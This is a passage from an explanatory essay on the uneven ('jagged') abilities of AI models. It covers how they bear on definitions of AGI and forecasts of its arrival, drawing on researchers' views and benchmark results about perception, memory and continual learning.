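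A few gaps can matter even when a claim of general intelligence covers only "most" tasks. The weaknesses Mollick found, such as failing to notice that a course was dull or a paper too long, can affect almost any project, so a single weak ability can spoil many tasks. But a model can be very bad at a rarely needed skill, such as tracing tangled ropes, and still do most tasks well. How much a gap matters depends on how many tasks need the ability, which neither equal weights nor human correlations capture.

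Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but barely articulate. He argues that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

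On this view, unevenness concerns a system's level, not its generality. The distinction is sensible, but it makes generality quite easy to achieve. A model that gives a different wrong answer each time it tries to count rings is still general in the sense that it attempts the task. Whether it can replace a person depends on whether it succeeds. Most models also can't attempt physical tasks without a robot and software to connect them to it.

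#### People as the yardstick

A more fundamental objection is that the human profile isn't special. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", since there is no reason to think people are the most intelligent systems possible. A person and a machine with different strengths would each look jagged when measured against the other. Burnell and colleagues note that some AI systems have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving distance by laser, and they expect more such abilities to appear that don't fit their list.

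This is a good argument against treating every departure from the human profile as a defect, but the comparison is still useful. People designed jobs, tools and buildings around human abilities, so a system that lacks one of those abilities will have problems that a system with an extra sense will not. The human profile is a reasonable standard for judging whether AI can take over human work, but a much less obvious one for judging intelligence in general.

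Melanie Mitchell puts more weight on the body and drives that come with human intelligence. Drives such as hunger and curiosity give people a reason to act, and so to learn from the results. Burnell and colleagues avoid the issue by assessing what a system can accomplish, not how. If a system without a body or drives matched people on all ten faculties, Mitchell's objection would no longer be a reason to doubt its abilities, though their absence could still explain why those abilities had been hard to produce. Results from robots don't settle the matter, because developers have improved robots with recordings of human movements as well as with practice.

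#### Danger without generality

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts that AGI will arrive at a single moment. Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that Bengio told the New Delhi summit that systems may be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands". The International AI Safety Report, which he was launching, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Such an agent would be useful to an attacker even if it failed at simple tasks such as reading a clock.

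Bengio's and Hassabis's positions are compatible, because Bengio was discussing when to take precautions and Hassabis was describing what a fully general system would need. Bengio is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, which lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can carry out cyberattacks on power grids and one that can create viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Governments and companies that wait for AGI before acting could therefore wait too long. Limits tied to particular abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, can apply before AGI arrives.

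Unevenness can also persist while AI changes the economy. Todd reports that the policy researcher Helen Toner expects AI to remain extremely jagged long into that period. Todd prefers to track specific milestones, such as the automation of programming or AI research, and puts the chance of automating AI research before 2029 at about 25%. He thinks automating it could lead to fully general AI soon afterwards, since the systems could work on their own remaining weaknesses. That seems most plausible for gaps that better software can close. A system that lacks data about handling objects would still need someone to record that data or robots to practise on, and neither recording nor practice can go much faster than real time.

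### What the cause of a gap implies for forecasts

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that most of the remaining gaps need only ordinary engineering. Khoja also co-authored the ten-ability definition. They break down the 43 points that GPT-5 lost. It lost sixteen for handling pictures and sounds (six in vision, six in working memory and four in hearing), ten for storing memories, seven for speed, six for retrieving memories, three for reasoning and one for knowledge.

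They think perception also explains much of the loss in reasoning. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of visual patterns, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description in words instead of the picture. In another experiment, enlarging a puzzle without changing its logic lowered models' scores. If they are right, better vision would raise several of the ten scores at once.

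Vision is also improving quickly. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, compared with 88.9% for people. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. Khoja and Hiscott are equally optimistic about IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, although the best models did only slightly better than chance. They base this on the general trend and have no evidence of progress on IntPhys 2 itself. LeCun and others think understanding physics may need more fundamental advances.

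Khoja and Hiscott suspect that the large companies have given hearing low priority. A small company, Sesame AI, had built better voice models than the large companies had. Khoja and Hiscott recommend better audio data, with clear labels for accents and emotional expressions. Invented facts also seem solvable to them, because Anthropic's models produced far fewer than OpenAI's.

The exception is storing memories, which they expect to require a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so it can't retain what it encounters in use. More pretraining data would not help, however well chosen, because the model would need to learn from events that happen after training.

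Khoja personally gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. This threshold avoids much of the problem with averages. Each ability is worth ten points, so a model can total more than 95 only by earning more than half the points on every ability, which it could not do without lasting memory. But the forecast covers only the ten abilities in the definition, so a model could pass the threshold and still be unable to do other things, such as stack bowls.

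#### Gaps in data and gaps in learning

If a weakness comes from missing data, a forecaster can estimate how long it will take to fix. Suppose skill at handling objects rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in recordings, as recognition of objects in pictures roughly did. The largest collections of recorded physical activity have grown from about 10,000 hours to a million, which is two tenfold increases. Two more would bring them to 100 million hours. Ten thousand people who each recorded 2,000 hours of work a year would need five years to produce that much. This is expensive but possible, and better recordings could reduce the amount needed. The uncertainty is mainly about cost and whether the trend continues.

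A weakness in how models learn could disappear within a year of a good idea or remain for decades, and past improvement in test scores gives little indication of which. Forecasts that depend on solving continual learning should therefore cover a wide range of dates. Hassabis's estimate points to 2031 to 2034, later than Khoja's even odds by 2028, partly because Hassabis requires more, including the creativity to come up with new scientific questions.

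The two kinds of gap can be hard to tell apart, and developers can sometimes work around either kind. OpenAI's memory features greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without new training data. Such workarounds may be enough for many products even if continual learning remains unsolved. But a gap in the data can be difficult to close if nobody can record the missing information cheaply, as with touch.

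If models generalise much worse than people, as Ilya Sutskever claims, forecasting has a further problem. Developers work on the weaknesses that tests reveal, so test scores can rise while equally serious weaknesses remain elsewhere. A forecast based on a fixed list of ten abilities would then be too optimistic. Results on questions written after a model's training are a better guide. The recent gains on Humanity's Sixth Sense are encouraging in this respect.

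The cause of a gap can also affect whether closing it counts as progress towards AGI. Under the definitions of Hendrycks and colleagues or Mollick, which depend only on performance, a model that learns to read clocks from ten million extra pictures has closed the gap. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and should learn and reason better than people from far less data. By that standard, needing ten million pictures is the weakness, and the model still has it after training on them.
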